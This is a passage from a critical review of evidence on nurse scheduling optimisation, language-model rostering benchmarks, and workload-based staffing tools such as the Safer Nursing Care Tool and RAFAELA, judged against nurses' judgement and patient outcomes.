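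*Optimization Automates Emergency Department Nurse Scheduling at Hartford Hospital*, by Na, Pauphilet and colleagues, gives an unusually full account of one project from first calculations to daily use. The Connecticut hospital has 867 beds and about 100,000 emergency visits a year. Around 200 nurses work in its emergency department, in 13 positions from triage to resuscitation, and a nurse's experience determines which positions she can fill. Each six-week roster contains about 3,600 nurse-shifts.

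Before the project, the department used the same staffing levels every day of the week, and for most positions at every hour, although patient numbers varied. Managers and schedulers assigned staff by hand to meet those levels. The hospital estimated that the process took 88 hours of work per cycle. Building the roster took only 12 of those hours, while shift swaps took 24 and daily team sheets took 48.

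The software first decides how many nurses each position needs. It takes six weeks of patient records and applies fixed ratios, such as one nurse to five patients in the main treatment areas. These data are ten weeks old by the time anyone works the shifts, so the program also looks at how much demand has shifted over ten-week gaps in the past and builds a range $U$ of plausible demands. It then looks for the plan $z$ that minimises

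$$\max_{h \in U}\,\text{shortage}(z,h) \;+\; a\cdot\text{shifts}(z) \;+\; b\cdot\text{changes}(z).$$

The first term is the worst shortage that any demand $h$ in the range would cause. The second is the number of nurse-shifts, and the third is the number of changes from the current plan. People choose the weights $a$ and $b$. A second program then assigns named nurses to shifts, much as in the six-nurse example, with points for preferred dates, shift patterns and training. Both programs use conventional optimisation, with no language model.

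The paper's main results are 5–8% lower staffing costs, 8–25% better cover, 85% less overtime and 5% higher nurse satisfaction. All four come from calculations made before the software went into use in March 2023.

| Measure | Existing plan | Optimised plan | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse-shifts a day, late 2020 | 56 | 51.3 | Calculation |
| Missing nurse-shifts a day, late 2020 | 0.17 | 0.12 | Calculation |
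| Nurse-shifts a day, summer 2021 | 48.3 | 45.7 | Calculation |
| Overtime shifts a day, summer 2021 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Calculation |
| Dissatisfaction score, summer 2021 | 101 | 96 | Calculation |
| Nurse-shifts a day, winter 2022–23 | 66 | 64.4 | Calculation |
| Missing nurse-shifts a day, winter 2022–23 | 5.08 | 4.66 | Calculation |
| Overtime shifts, spring 2023 | not given | 0 | Roster as announced |
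| Preferred dates granted, spring 2023 | not given | 92% | Roster as announced |
| Nurses in 11 a.m.–11 p.m. posts | 4.9% | 14.7% | Hospital's report |

The 2020 saving in nurse-shifts looks reliable. A planner who knew the demand in advance would have needed 49.8 shifts a day, so the software achieved about three quarters of the possible reduction. The evidence that cover improved that year is much weaker. The improvement was a twentieth of a nurse-shift a day, and it varied greatly across the three overlapping test periods.

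The 5% gain is in a "satisfaction" score that the program calculates from the preferences nurses entered, not from asking nurses whether they liked their rosters.

In the comparison of staffing levels, the software had recent patient data, while the existing plan was a template that had been in place for decades. The result shows that matching staff to demand works better than ignoring demand, but not how well a manager would have done with the same data and the freedom to vary staffing levels.

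The department's nurse leaders refused the software's first proposal, which cut the number of shifts by 8%. They valued the stability of the old staffing levels, cared more about shortages than about cost, and doubted that data from the pandemic could predict the next six weeks. Their doubt about the data was reasonable, because visits rose gradually through 2021 and ten-week-old data would tend to understate demand. The team gave recent weeks more weight, adjusted the balance between shortages and cost, and added the penalty for changes. The leaders were more comfortable with the second proposal. Much of the dispute had been about goals, so changing the program's target helped to resolve it.

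The hospital projects savings of $728,088 a year. Of this, $569,400 comes from assuming that the 2.6 shifts a day saved in the 2021 calculation would be saved all year. But the hospital had to use all the hours in its nurses' contracts, so it turned spare shifts into training, which it still pays for. By late 2022 the department was about five nurse-shifts short every day and had little surplus to cut. The wage saving is therefore doubtful. The better-supported gains are extra training and fewer working weekends. From January 2021 the department moved 80 nurses to working every third weekend, two to seven months earlier than its seniority rule required.

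The spring 2023 roster did well on overtime and preferred dates, but the paper gives no comparable figures for the last handmade rosters. Hospital staff who ran the project and employees of the consultancy that built the software helped write the paper, so an independent follow-up would be valuable.

### Calling in extra nurses for a surge

Hartford's software sets its plan weeks ahead. Emergency departments can also call in extra nurses at higher pay shortly before a busy shift, and Hu, Chan and Dong (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, worked out when this is worth the money. They write the arrival rate for a shift as

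$$\Lambda = \lambda + \lambda^{\alpha}X,$$

where $\lambda$ is the average rate and $X$ is a random number that averages zero. Even if the department knew the rate exactly, chance would make the number of arrivals vary by about $\sqrt{\lambda}$. When $\alpha$ is above one half, uncertainty about the rate itself outweighs chance in a large department, and waiting for a better forecast pays. At a New York emergency department with more than 90,000 patients a year, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.77.

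The method sets a base level of staff weeks ahead and tops it up just before the shift if necessary. In its simplest form, the top-up brings staffing to the level needed for $R + \beta\sqrt{R}$ patients, where $R$ is the expected number under care at once and $\beta$ depends on how costly waiting is compared with nurses. With $\beta = 1$, a department expecting 100 patients staffs for 110 and one expecting 25 staffs for 30, so the smaller department needs a proportionally larger margin. The forecasts are simple linear regressions. Adding recent arrivals, weather and internet searches for "flu" cut the typical error from 15.9 patients a shift to 14.0.

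In a simulated year, the method met the same waiting targets for 10–16% less money than a formula that fixes all staffing weeks ahead, with no call-ins. Managers at the real hospital could already call in extra nurses, so some of the saving comes from an option they already had. Hu and colleagues assume that the decision to call in nurses comes immediately before the shift, and they warn that the simulation leaves out many important details of real departments.

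*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of the method in a working emergency department, this time against managers' usual practice. For 57 days nurse leaders staffed the department as they always had. For the next 69 days they received a daily email with a forecast and a recommended staffing level for the following day. After adjustment for patient numbers and waiting times, staffing cost $162 an hour less in the second period. The average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes, and the total length of stay didn't change significantly.

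Most or all of the saving could have come from failing to fill shifts, rather than from the software finding a cheaper plan. The department averaged 21.1 nurses at any time in the first period and 18.6 in the second, when it was on average 3.5 nurses below what the software recommended. The software therefore recommended about 22 nurses, more than the managers had used before. The saving works out at about $65 an hour for each of the 2.5 fewer nurses, close to the $67.50 used for a surge nurse in the earlier simulation.

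The leaders' own reports fit this explanation. For day shifts, they reported following the recommendation 17.4% of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 40.6% of the time. The low adherence therefore reflected a lack of staff more than algorithm aversion. Leaders did sometimes override the recommendation by calling in more nurses because they expected more patients, but the published results don't show whether those patients came.

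The pilot offers some evidence in the software's favour. Staffing followed patient numbers more closely in the second period, with the average squared gap between them down by 34%. But there was no comparison department, and the number of nurses on staff fell from 60 to 53 between the two periods, so the cause of the improvement is hard to identify.

*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulates intensive care staffing when extra staff take two hours to arrive. In an artificial 24-hour surge, a rule that added staff only after a shortage had appeared left a shortage of 35 nurse-hours. Software that forecast patients' deterioration and allowed for uncertainty in its forecasts reduced this to 24. Many charge nurses would act sooner than the rule did, because they can see their patients getting worse.

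### Repairing a roster after absences

When a nurse calls in sick, a repair program starts from the published roster $x^0$ and looks for a new one, $x$, that restores cover without upsetting too many people's plans. In general form, it minimises

$$\text{wages}(x) + \sum_k p_k \cdot \text{changes}_k(x, x^0),$$

where $k$ stands for a kind of change and $p_k$ is its penalty. Doneda and colleagues, for example, make it cheaper to call on a nurse who is already in reserve than to take away someone's day off or move her to a different shift.

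Trying every possible repair would take too long on a large ward. A common shortcut, called large neighbourhood search, removes part of the roster, refills it as well as possible, keeps the new roster if it is better, and repeats. After Dan's sick call, the program might clear Amara's, Chloe's and Dan's shifts for Wednesday and Thursday, and quickly find the swap between Amara and Chloe. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version in which a generative AI model helps choose which part to remove.

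Researchers have usually tested repair methods against other methods rather than against human planners. Doneda and colleagues entered all the absences into the roster before solving the repair problem. A manager learns of absences one at a time, and may use her best reserve on Monday without knowing that the ward will need that person more on Thursday. The computed cost of repairs is therefore likely to be lower than anyone could achieve on a real ward.

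Repairing a computed roster by hand can be hard. Karashima and Hirasawa (2009), in *Implications for Developing Information System on Nursing Administration*, gave a Japanese head nurse a program that produced a roster with a few broken rules. She found it easier to start again than to fix the roster, because each correction broke another rule. They then built her a spreadsheet that left the decisions to her and counted broken rules as she worked, and nurses at another hospital preferred this to their usual automated system. The project ran from 1999 to 2003 and the program used a crude search method, so modern software should leave fewer errors to fix. But two decades later, Hartford's managers also couldn't feasibly rearrange an optimised roster by hand, and the team had to build software that let them change a requirement and run the program again.

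At the University of Yamanashi Hospital, planned leave and long illnesses often make it impossible to satisfy every hard rule. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* explains that the program then allows violations and penalises the square of each shortfall, so being two nurses short counts four times as much as being one short. This spreads shortages evenly, but a head nurse might prefer one bad shift on a quiet Sunday to four slightly short shifts during the week. The formula would rate her choice as worse unless she had specified that the Sunday was quiet.

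### Language models that write rosters

With a language model, a manager could in principle describe her ward in ordinary words, and the hospital would not have to write formulas. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 149 nurse rostering problems from two standard collections and on nearly 1,000 other scheduling problems, all turned into text. Each model had to write out the finished schedule without tools or an optimisation program. The table gives the share of rosters that broke no hard rule.

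| Problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostering competition, average of 13 models | 97% | 62% | 2% |
| Rostering competition, GPT-5.5 | 97% | 67% | 0% |
| Nurse scheduling library, average of 13 models | 28% | 31% | 29% |
| Nurse scheduling library, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 85% | 89% |

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the best model overall, but it solved none of the 18 hardest competition problems. Nine of the 13 models solved exactly 12 of the 18 medium-difficulty problems, which suggests that the other six problems share an obstacle and that the failures weren't random.

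The way a problem was described also affected the results. Across all types of scheduling problem, five models broke rules at noticeably different rates when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. Order alone didn't affect GPT-5.5, but its share of valid schedules fell from 84% to 61.5% when order, theme and phrasing changed together. This matters because a head nurse describing her ward won't use a standard order or standard phrases.

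Valid schedules can still be poor. On plainly worded problems, GPT-5.5's typical valid schedule was 4.3% worse than the best known solution, but a few were so much worse that the average gap was 747%.

No human planner took part, so these results don't show whether the models are better or worse than a head nurse. The test also left out the most promising approach, in which a language model writes down the rules and an optimisation program searches for a roster, and stronger models have appeared since. The test is good evidence against letting models of early 2026 write complicated rosters unaided, but little evidence of how well a current AI agent with an optimiser would do.

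*LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (Jha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for scheduling hospital anaesthetists in which a language model reads free-text notes on old schedules and extracts preferences and unstated constraints. These feed into predictions of who will be available, and an optimiser then builds the schedule. The method could use some of what only a manager knew, provided someone had written it down.

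Nurse rostering lacks such a comparison, but one exists for patient appointments. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's scheduling of radiotherapy treatments with six weeks of a real clinic's schedule, covering 2,043 appointments. The result wouldn't carry over to nurses, who need rest between night shifts, but a hospital could use the same study design for nurse rosters. None of these three studies had a language model repair a nurse roster after a nurse called in sick.

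### Why a better score may not mean a better roster

An optimiser usually does better than a hand-made schedule on the measure it was built to minimise. Hartford's program used certain nurse-to-patient ratios to keep shortages low, and the researchers then used the same ratios to count shortages. If one nurse to five patients is the wrong ratio for that department, the schedule and its assessment share the same error.

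Comparing rosters by score also misses rules that nobody has written down. Suppose the manager of the six-nurse ward knows that Dan and Eve must not work together, but the computed roster puts them both on Wednesday's day shift. She would instead give Eve Monday and Tuesday, and Farid Wednesday and Thursday. Both rosters score 20 points, so they would tie, although only hers is usable. If keeping Dan and Eve apart had meant refusing one more request, her roster would have scored 30 and ranked below the computed one.

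Such rules take a long time to find. At Yamanashi, the rounds of criticism and correction took about a year for one demanding ward. The team is now trialling a system in six wards, but says people underestimate the work of reviewing a computed roster. A study that measured only computing time would leave out this work.

The published roster also differs from the one that nurses work. Hartford's staff had spent twice as long managing swaps as building the roster. *Review of an Automated Rostering System from a Nurse Manager's Perspective* reports Kerr and Timony's 2007 survey of 40 users of an automated system at a Dublin hospital. Of those users, 66% adjusted the roster after the software generated it, and 32% entered more than half of it by hand. Sick leave and swaps then led to daily changes. A "computed" roster may be largely the manager's work by the time anyone can measure its effect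 on patients. In Toronto's care homes, the team hoped that giving staff their preferred shifts would reduce absence, but *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* reports that nobody had collected the absence data systematically enough to check.

The case for computed rosters is strongest when there are many explicit rules, many nurses and weeks to plan. A program can check 3,600 nurse-shifts, 13 positions and 200 people's preferences, which is more than anyone can keep in mind. Toronto's handmade schedules sometimes broke requirements that the computed ones always met. Rollwagen and colleagues found few scheduling tools that researchers had evaluated in real use, but one, used for 156 nurses, substantially reduced scheduling time and errors. Some of the time saved has little to do with better decisions, though. More than half of Hartford's 88 hours went on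 team sheets, which software can fill in without optimising anything.

Same-day changes, by contrast, are small enough for a manager to think through, and much of the useful information, such as who might agree to come in, may not be in any database. The pilot by Hu and colleagues comes closest to testing software on these changes, but its recommendations arrived the day before, and often there weren't enough nurses to carry them out. None of the studies here compared how a manager and a program would fill the same last-minute gap, given the same information and list of available staff. Hospitals could start by recording what the software would have recommended each time a manager fills a gap on her own. That would show how often the software's choice differs from the manager's, but not how the software's choice would have turned out.

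## Staffing tools compared with nurses' judgement of need

Checking whether a schedule has enough nurses requires a figure for how many the ward needs. Researchers have mostly tested the staffing tools that produce this figure by comparing them with professional judgement. This is a good test only if the judgement is right.

### From patient categories to posts

The Safer Nursing Care Tool needs only a calculator, although many hospitals now enter the scores into a computer every day. It sorts patients into five categories, each with a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock. The table applies the method to an imaginary ward of 24 patients. Its category descriptions follow *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025), but its multipliers are round numbers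 for illustration.

| Level | Description | Patients | Posts per patient | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stable, with needs an ordinary ward can meet | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1a | Acutely ill, or more likely to deteriorate | 5 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 1b | Stable, but more dependent on nurses | 12 | 1.7 | 20.4 |
| 2 | Unstable, at risk and in need of specialised care | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Needs support for several organs | 0 | – | 0 |
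| Total | | 24 | | 35.4 |

On this day's scores the ward needs 35.4 posts, and the average over at least 20 days becomes the recommended number.

The multipliers include headroom for time away, so anyone checking a single day's staffing has to take it out again. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*, remove an allowance of 22% and assume a 37.5-hour week. For the imaginary ward, that gives

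$$\frac{35.4}{1.22}\times\frac{37.5}{7}\approx 155\ \text{hours a day},$$

which is 6.5 hours per patient, or thirteen 12-hour shifts. The tool leaves it to professional judgement how many of the thirteen should go to registered nurses and how many to assistants.

Small differences in scoring can change the number of posts required. If the nurse moves three of the stable patients to level 1b because they need help with washing and eating, the requirement rises by 2.1 posts.

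The first multipliers were experts' estimates. Later ones are based on observations of about 40,000 episodes of care on wards that met a set standard of quality. Observers can record how much time nurses spend on a patient, but on a busy ward that may be less than the patient needs. The accuracy of the multipliers therefore depends on how well the quality standard excludes wards where patients get too little care.

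### Setting RAFAELA's target from nurses' ratings

RAFAELA, which dates from Finland in the late 1990s, uses nurses' opinions to set the target itself. Fagerström and Vainikainen (2014), in *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload*, report that almost every Finnish hospital had adopted it and that hospitals in Norway, Iceland, Sweden and the Netherlands were doing the same. It works in four steps:

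1. Nurses score every patient each day from 1 to 4 in six areas of care, such as nutrition and medication, hygiene, and teaching and emotional support. A patient gets between 6 and 24 points.
2. The hospital adds up the points and divides them by the number of nurses who worked that day. A ward with 240 points and ten nurses has 24 points per nurse.
3. For four to six weeks, every nurse also rates each shift from −3 to +3, where 0 means that staffing matched the patients' needs.
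4. A linear regression fits a straight line to the daily averages. The workload at which the line crosses 0 becomes the ward's target.

Suppose that heavier shifts get higher ratings and the fitted line is

$$\text{rating} = 0.2\times(\text{points per nurse}) - 4.4.$$

The rating is 0 at 22 points per nurse. At that level, the ward's 240 points require 10.9 nurses, so ten nurses were about one too few.

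The target depends on what nurses regard as a normal shift. Nurses who have worked short-handed for years might rate a shift with 26 points per nurse as 0. On their ward, RAFAELA would calculate that the same patients need only 9.2 nurses.

Nurses' ratings also reflect things other than their patients. Fagerström and Vainikainen analysed 1,351 comments from Finnish nurses about what else had made a shift heavier or lighter. Missing substitutes, faulty equipment and constant telephone calls made shifts heavier, while one nurse found the work lighter when Finland won the ice hockey world championship. Averaging ratings over several weeks removes most of the effect of one-off events, but not the effect of lasting problems such as a shortage of substitutes.

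For *Exploring nurse managers' perception of using the RAFAELA system*, Lillehol, Lønning and Andersen (2017) interviewed 12 nurse managers in Oslo. The managers valued the system's reports for budgeting and allocating staff, but they found the scoring time-consuming and pointed out that the system counts a new graduate and a highly experienced nurse as equal.

### The Safer Nursing Care Tool on 81 wards

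Griffiths and colleagues tested the English tool on 81 medical and surgical wards in four hospital trusts during 2017. At least twice a day, the nurse in charge scored the patients and answered three questions about the previous shift: whether there had been enough staff for good care, whether nurses had left necessary care undone, and whether staff had missed breaks. For 22,364 ward-days, the researchers could compare the tool's staffing requirement with the nurse's answer about whether there had been enough staff.

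They also checked how much the recommended number of posts depends on which days a ward measures. For each ward they drew 1,000 samples of 20 days from the year's records, then repeated this with larger samples. They counted wards that changed a lot during the year as two, and some had too few days for the largest samples.

| Days measured | Average width of the 95% range, in posts | Average margin either way | Wards within one post either way | Wards within half a post either way |
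|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.1% | 27 of 86 | 3 of 86 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 3.0% | 56 of 86 | 7 of 86 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.9% | 74 of 82 | 31 of 82 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 1.4% | 73 of 77 | 53 of 77 |

With the recommended minimum of 20 days, fewer than a third of wards got a staffing estimate to within one post, even though a 4.1% margin sounds small. A hospital that measures 20 days in a row probably gets a less precise estimate than the table suggests, because neighbouring days share many of the same patients.

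The nurses' answers matter more than the precision of the estimate, because a precise estimate can still be wrong. Nurses reported enough staff on 78% of shifts, although this ranged from 24% to 100% between wards. For each hour per patient per day that registered-nurse staffing fell below the tool's estimated requirement, the odds that nurses reported enough staff fell by 11%, and the odds of care being left undone rose by 14%. Nurses' reports therefore tended to be worse on days when the tool showed a larger shortfall.

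The agreement is weak, though. On a ward where nurses report enough staff on 78% of shifts, an 11% fall in the odds lowers that figure only to 76%, even though an hour's shortfall is about a quarter of the registered-nurse time that the average patient received each day. The agreement may be weak partly because nurses answered about their last shift, while the shortfall covered 24 hours.

The relationship between staffing and the nurses' answers was close to a straight line, with no sign of levelling off at the tool's recommended figure. If that figure marked the point where a ward has enough nurses, adding staff beyond it would hardly have changed the answers.

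The tool also fits some wards better than others. At the same shortfall, nurses on surgical wards had 46% lower odds of reporting enough staff than nurses on other wards. Surgical wards may have extra work that the categories miss, such as escorting patients, or their nurses may expect more. In one specialist hospital, the average ward had 50% more staff than the tool's estimate of need. Either the tool missed much of the work there or the hospital was generously staffed, and these data can't show which.

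Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool can support professional judgement but can't replace it. The tool's wide margins and the kinds of work it leaves out are good reasons for caution. But the study used professional judgement as its "gold standard", for lack of anything better, so it couldn't test whether that judgement was right.

### The same patients, different requirements

Changing the tool can alter the estimated staffing requirement far more than measuring for longer. The review of staffing methods by Griffiths and colleagues describes a study that used five systems to assess the same 256 patients. The systems' estimates were highly correlated, but the average requirement ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours per patient per day. On a ward of 24 patients, that range is equivalent to about 13 to 22 twelve-hour shifts a day.

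In a more recent test on one Brazilian ward, described in *Comparison of patient classification systems for dimensioning nursing staff*, Guardalupe, Brum and colleagues (2023) scored 260 patients with two tools that the national nursing council recommends. One tool called for 53 staff and the other for 67. The ward employed 60, so a manager could have justified either cutting seven posts or adding seven, depending on the tool.

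Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, because the assessors agreed on 93% of ratings after training. The tool that gave the higher staffing requirement also counts care planning, emotional support and health education. It has no category for patients who are stable but highly dependent, so it may place them in a more intensive one. The 2020 review reported a similar pattern elsewhere, with higher requirements from tools that cover more aspects of care. A tool that counts more work is more complete, but its total may still be wrong.

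Detailed timings don't remove the problem, because the same task can take very different amounts of time. In Belgian research that the review describes, the middle half of timings for settling a bedridden patient ran from 5 to almost 26 minutes. A tool that uses the average can badly underestimate the nursing time needed on a day when several patients take longer.

The review found no evidence that staffing tools improve outcomes or use nurses more efficiently than professional judgement does, largely because few researchers had looked. Three Australian hospitals had fewer deaths after they adopted a method based on nursing hours per patient, but they also had more nurses, which may explain the whole improvement. A fair test of the method would compare different ways of distributing the same number of nurses.

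### Estimating workload from hospital records

Meredith and colleagues report that scoring a 30-bed ward three times a day can take a senior nurse up to half an hour, and that entering the data takes longer still. They built an algorithm to estimate the tool's result from information hospitals already record.

The data came from one English hospital trust between February 2017 and February 2020. Of 71,027 ward assessments, the researchers kept the 48,493 in which the number of patients matched the hospital's admission records. The algorithm is a generalised additive model, a conventional statistical method that fits a smooth curve to each input and adds the results. Its inputs include patients' ages, diagnoses, ward transfers and a score based on vital signs at admission. The researchers fitted the model to a random three quarters of the assessments and tested it on the rest.

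The estimates differed from the tool's figure by 4.9% on average, or about two posts on a ward of 24 patients, and 95% of them were within 14%. For comparison, RAFAELA treats staffing within 15% of measured demand as acceptable.

The algorithm's 4.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because workload per patient doesn't vary much. The algorithm explained 65% of the variation, which implies that guessing the overall average every time would have given a typical error of about 11%, compared with 6.5% for the algorithm. The most useful input was whether the ward was an admission unit, and the tool's own rules give those units multipliers about 10% higher. The test used other days on the same wards, so it doesn't show how well the algorithm would work in another hospital.

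The estimates were too low where workload was highest, including on the renal transplant and surgical high-care units, and too high on the private patient unit. The model fitted surgical high care and the private patient unit so badly that the researchers rebuilt it without them, so the 4.9% figure excludes both. The data included vital signs only from admission and nothing about how serious an operation had been, so the algorithm couldn't detect that a patient had deteriorated on the third day.

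Meredith and colleagues argue that automated estimates would be more objective, since nurses may score patients too high in the hope of getting more staff. On general and high-care wards, 59% of classifications were level 1b, which they suspect includes some errors. But the algorithm was trained on those classifications, so if nurses routinely scored patients too high, its estimates would be too high as well. It could still reduce inconsistency between nurses, and it would be harder to manipulate in future.

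Nurses' own experience of a shift is much harder to predict from records. In *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*, Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026) studied 42,035 shifts worked by 131 nurses on five Swiss wards from 2015 to 2019. They used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to predict when a nurse would rate her workload as high. The inputs were staffing, the number of patients, and patients' illnesses, arrivals and departures. The model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

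Differences between individual nurses accounted for about 31% of the variation in ratings and differences between wards for about 1%, though five wards are too few to say much about wards in general. A target based on ratings, like RAFAELA's, may therefore shift when a ward's nurses change. But the ratings also reflected working conditions. Nurses who worked more than ten hours had eight times the odds of reporting a high workload. Each additional patient who arrived during the shift raised the odds by 29%, and a daily headcount by category can miss these arrivals.

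A manager making same-day staffing decisions needs to know the next shift's workload. *Nursing Workload Prediction for Upcoming Shifts* (Hasselgård, Stafseth and Kirkevold, 2024) found that, at one Norwegian postoperative and intensive care unit, the night shift's workload score explained 55% of the variation in the day shift's score. Adding the number of patients raised this to 81%, but the researchers used the number who actually came, which a manager would not know the night before.

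### How managers combine figures and judgement

Managers usually combine staffing tools with their own judgement. For *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* (2025), Allen, Strange and colleagues studied three health organisations in England and three in Wales between 2021 and 2023, through 75 interviews and observations of staffing meetings and wards. Both countries expect managers to combine workload scores, data on quality of care and professional judgement, and Wales requires this by law. In practice, the weight managers gave to each depended on how soon the decision had to take effect.

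For the twice-yearly reviews of a ward's posts, senior nurses gather the tool's results and records of falls, pressure ulcers and medication errors. The ward manager checks whether the figures fit what she sees and describes what they leave out. One manager had three mental health patients who each needed one-to-one supervision, a need the tool didn't reflect. The ward manager's account then goes to directors of finance, operations and human resources, who tend to trust numbers more. One lead nurse said that when she asks for two more nurses and someone asks what they will do, she can describe the benefit but can't quantify it.

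The quality records can also miss poor care. Nurses on short-staffed wards put patients before paperwork, so some of the worst shifts may have the fewest incident reports. One head of nursing also described patients who waited until three in the afternoon for a wash, a delay that none of the three indicators would show.

Staffing decisions made on the day relied mainly on judgement. Only one of the six organisations had live workload data. In another, a senior nurse on call described walking round the wards with pen and paper from seven o'clock and finishing at half past nine if she was lucky. Even where live data existed, a matron said that professional judgement would probably override the numbers.

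Managers who judge where nurses are needed today can still miss problems that appear later. At one organisation, managers moved nurses every day from two well-run, fully staffed wards to wards that were short of staff. The nurses became fed up with not knowing where they would work, and some started to leave.

The staffing plans that managers signed also reflected more than need, because senior colleagues asked them to consider what they could afford and whom they could recruit. One matron expected her staffing to stay the same whatever her patients' acuity, because there was no money. If a researcher compares a staffing tool with such a plan and treats the plan as the manager's professional judgement, the result will partly reflect the budget.

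### No independent measure of need

Suppose a ward truly needs $N$ nurses and its nurses judge on average that it needs $J = N + b$, where $b$ is a bias they all share. The hospital then adjusts a tool until its average recommendation, $T$, equals $J$. The result is

$$T - J = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad T - N = b.$$

Researchers can measure how far the tool differs from the nurses, but not how far it differs from the true need, because nobody knows $N$. If the nurses have become used to working one short, $b$ is −1, and the tool and the nurses agree perfectly even though the ward is always one nurse short. Neither more data nor a more powerful algorithm trained on the same scores will reveal the problem.

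A tool calibrated on nurses' judgement can still expose inconsistency. If a nurse calls today's shift badly understaffed but she and her colleagues rated similar shifts 0 last month, either something is different about today or her rating is inconsistent with the earlier ones, and the manager can find out which. But the tool can't prove that the nurses' usual standard is too low or too high, because its target comes from that standard.

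When a staffing tool and a nurse disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Most studies of tools have this problem. Among the recent studies in Griffiths and colleagues' review that validated a measure by correlation, all but one compared it with what was in effect someone's professional judgement.

A better questionnaire helps make nurses' judgements more consistent but does not reduce bias. In *The Associations Between Nurses' Perceived Adequacy of Staffing and Quality of Nursing*, van der Mark, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) tested a 13-question staffing scale on 797 shifts in three Dutch hospitals. Each additional point on the scale, which runs from about −3 to +3, was associated with a quality-of-care rating about one point higher out of ten. However, the same nurse rated both staffing and quality at the end of the same shift, so her mood could have affected both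 answers.

The problem also limits what a hospital can learn from its own overrides. If it later measures need by the nurse in charge's acuity scores or view of the shift, it may learn only that nurses and managers think alike.

### What patient outcomes add

Deaths and readmissions can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of staffing. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) linked these outcomes to nurse rosters for about 77,000 admissions to 82 Japanese wards between April 2019 and March 2020. They classed a patient as understaffed if the nursing hours per patient during the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. They then paired understaffed patients with similar patients who had more nursing time, giving 28,846 pairs for comparing deaths.

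| Outcome after matching | At or above the ward's median | Below the ward's median |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Average length of stay | 13.8 days | 14.6 days |

Understaffing on day shifts showed a similar link with deaths, but understaffing on evening and night shifts did not. The size of the effect is uncertain, with the odds of death about 13% higher in the matched comparison and 22% higher in a regression. Before matching, the death rates were 2.5% and 3.3%, so differences between the patients explained more than half of the original gap. Unmeasured differences may explain some of the rest.

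Morioka and colleagues use the median as a substitute for the right staffing level, which they acknowledge is unknown. By this definition, a ward with far too few nurses and a ward with plenty would each count as adequately staffed about half the time. The study is good evidence that patients do worse when a ward has fewer nurses than usual, but it can't show that the usual number is enough.

Other studies examine how patient outcomes vary when staffing is above or below a tool's recommended level. The review by Griffiths and colleagues describes one English trust where registered-nurse staffing below the level planned with the Safer Nursing Care Tool was associated with a 9% higher hazard of death. The risk changed steadily with staffing, with no clear threshold at the recommended level. In Finland, Junttila, Koivu and colleagues concluded in *Hospital mortality and optimality of nursing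 workload* that RAFAELA's workload measure can predict hospital mortality. Other Finnish research in the Griffiths review found that patients fared worse when workload was above the "optimal" level and better when it was below.

The Finnish result counts against nurses' judgement as well as the tool, because the optimal level was based on nurses' own ratings. If extra staff caused the better outcomes, patients benefited from more nurses than the nurses considered sufficient. The nurses may have been used to tight staffing, or they may have reasonably believed that "enough" doesn't mean "as many as could possibly help".

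If harm keeps falling as a ward adds nurses, there is no natural point at which the ward has enough. The right number then depends on how much the hospital will pay to prevent harm, as in the earlier calculation where a missing nurse cost more than a spare one. Outcome studies can estimate how much harm one more nurse prevents, but people have to decide what preventing it is worth.

The evidence on outcomes is also mostly about registered nurses. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of research on safe staffing, finds no support for replacing them with assistants and reports that it remains unclear how many assistants are needed.

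Outcomes can also show whether a complicated tool is worth using. In one Finnish study in the 2020 review, RAFAELA's measure had no clear advantage over counting patients per nurse. Researchers can test nurses' judgement against outcomes too. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, for example, measures staffing by asking nurses whether their workload is safe, but it averages the answers for each hospital, so it can't test a nurse's judgement about a particular shift.

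A more direct test would take similar shifts that a tool rated as adequately staffed and compare patients' outcomes when the nurse agreed with outcomes when the nurse judged the shift short-staffed. Worse outcomes on the shifts the nurse judged short-staffed would be evidence that the nurse had noticed something the tool did not capture. None of the studies here made this comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 2.8% and 3.1%, researchers would need about 50,000 patients in each group. The Japanese wards averaged about 940 admissions a year, so reaching that number would take more than 100 wards a full year, even if every patient fell into one of the two groups.

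Hospitals would have to pool their records or use outcomes that are easier to detect. Allen and colleagues suggest length of stay and readmissions, which hospitals already record and which don't rely on a busy nurse finding time to fill in an incident report.

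## Controlled experiments on people working with scheduling advice

When a nurse rejects a recommendation on a real ward, usually nobody can tell whether she was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving people good or bad advice and recording how they respond.

### Good and bad advice on a simulated labour ward

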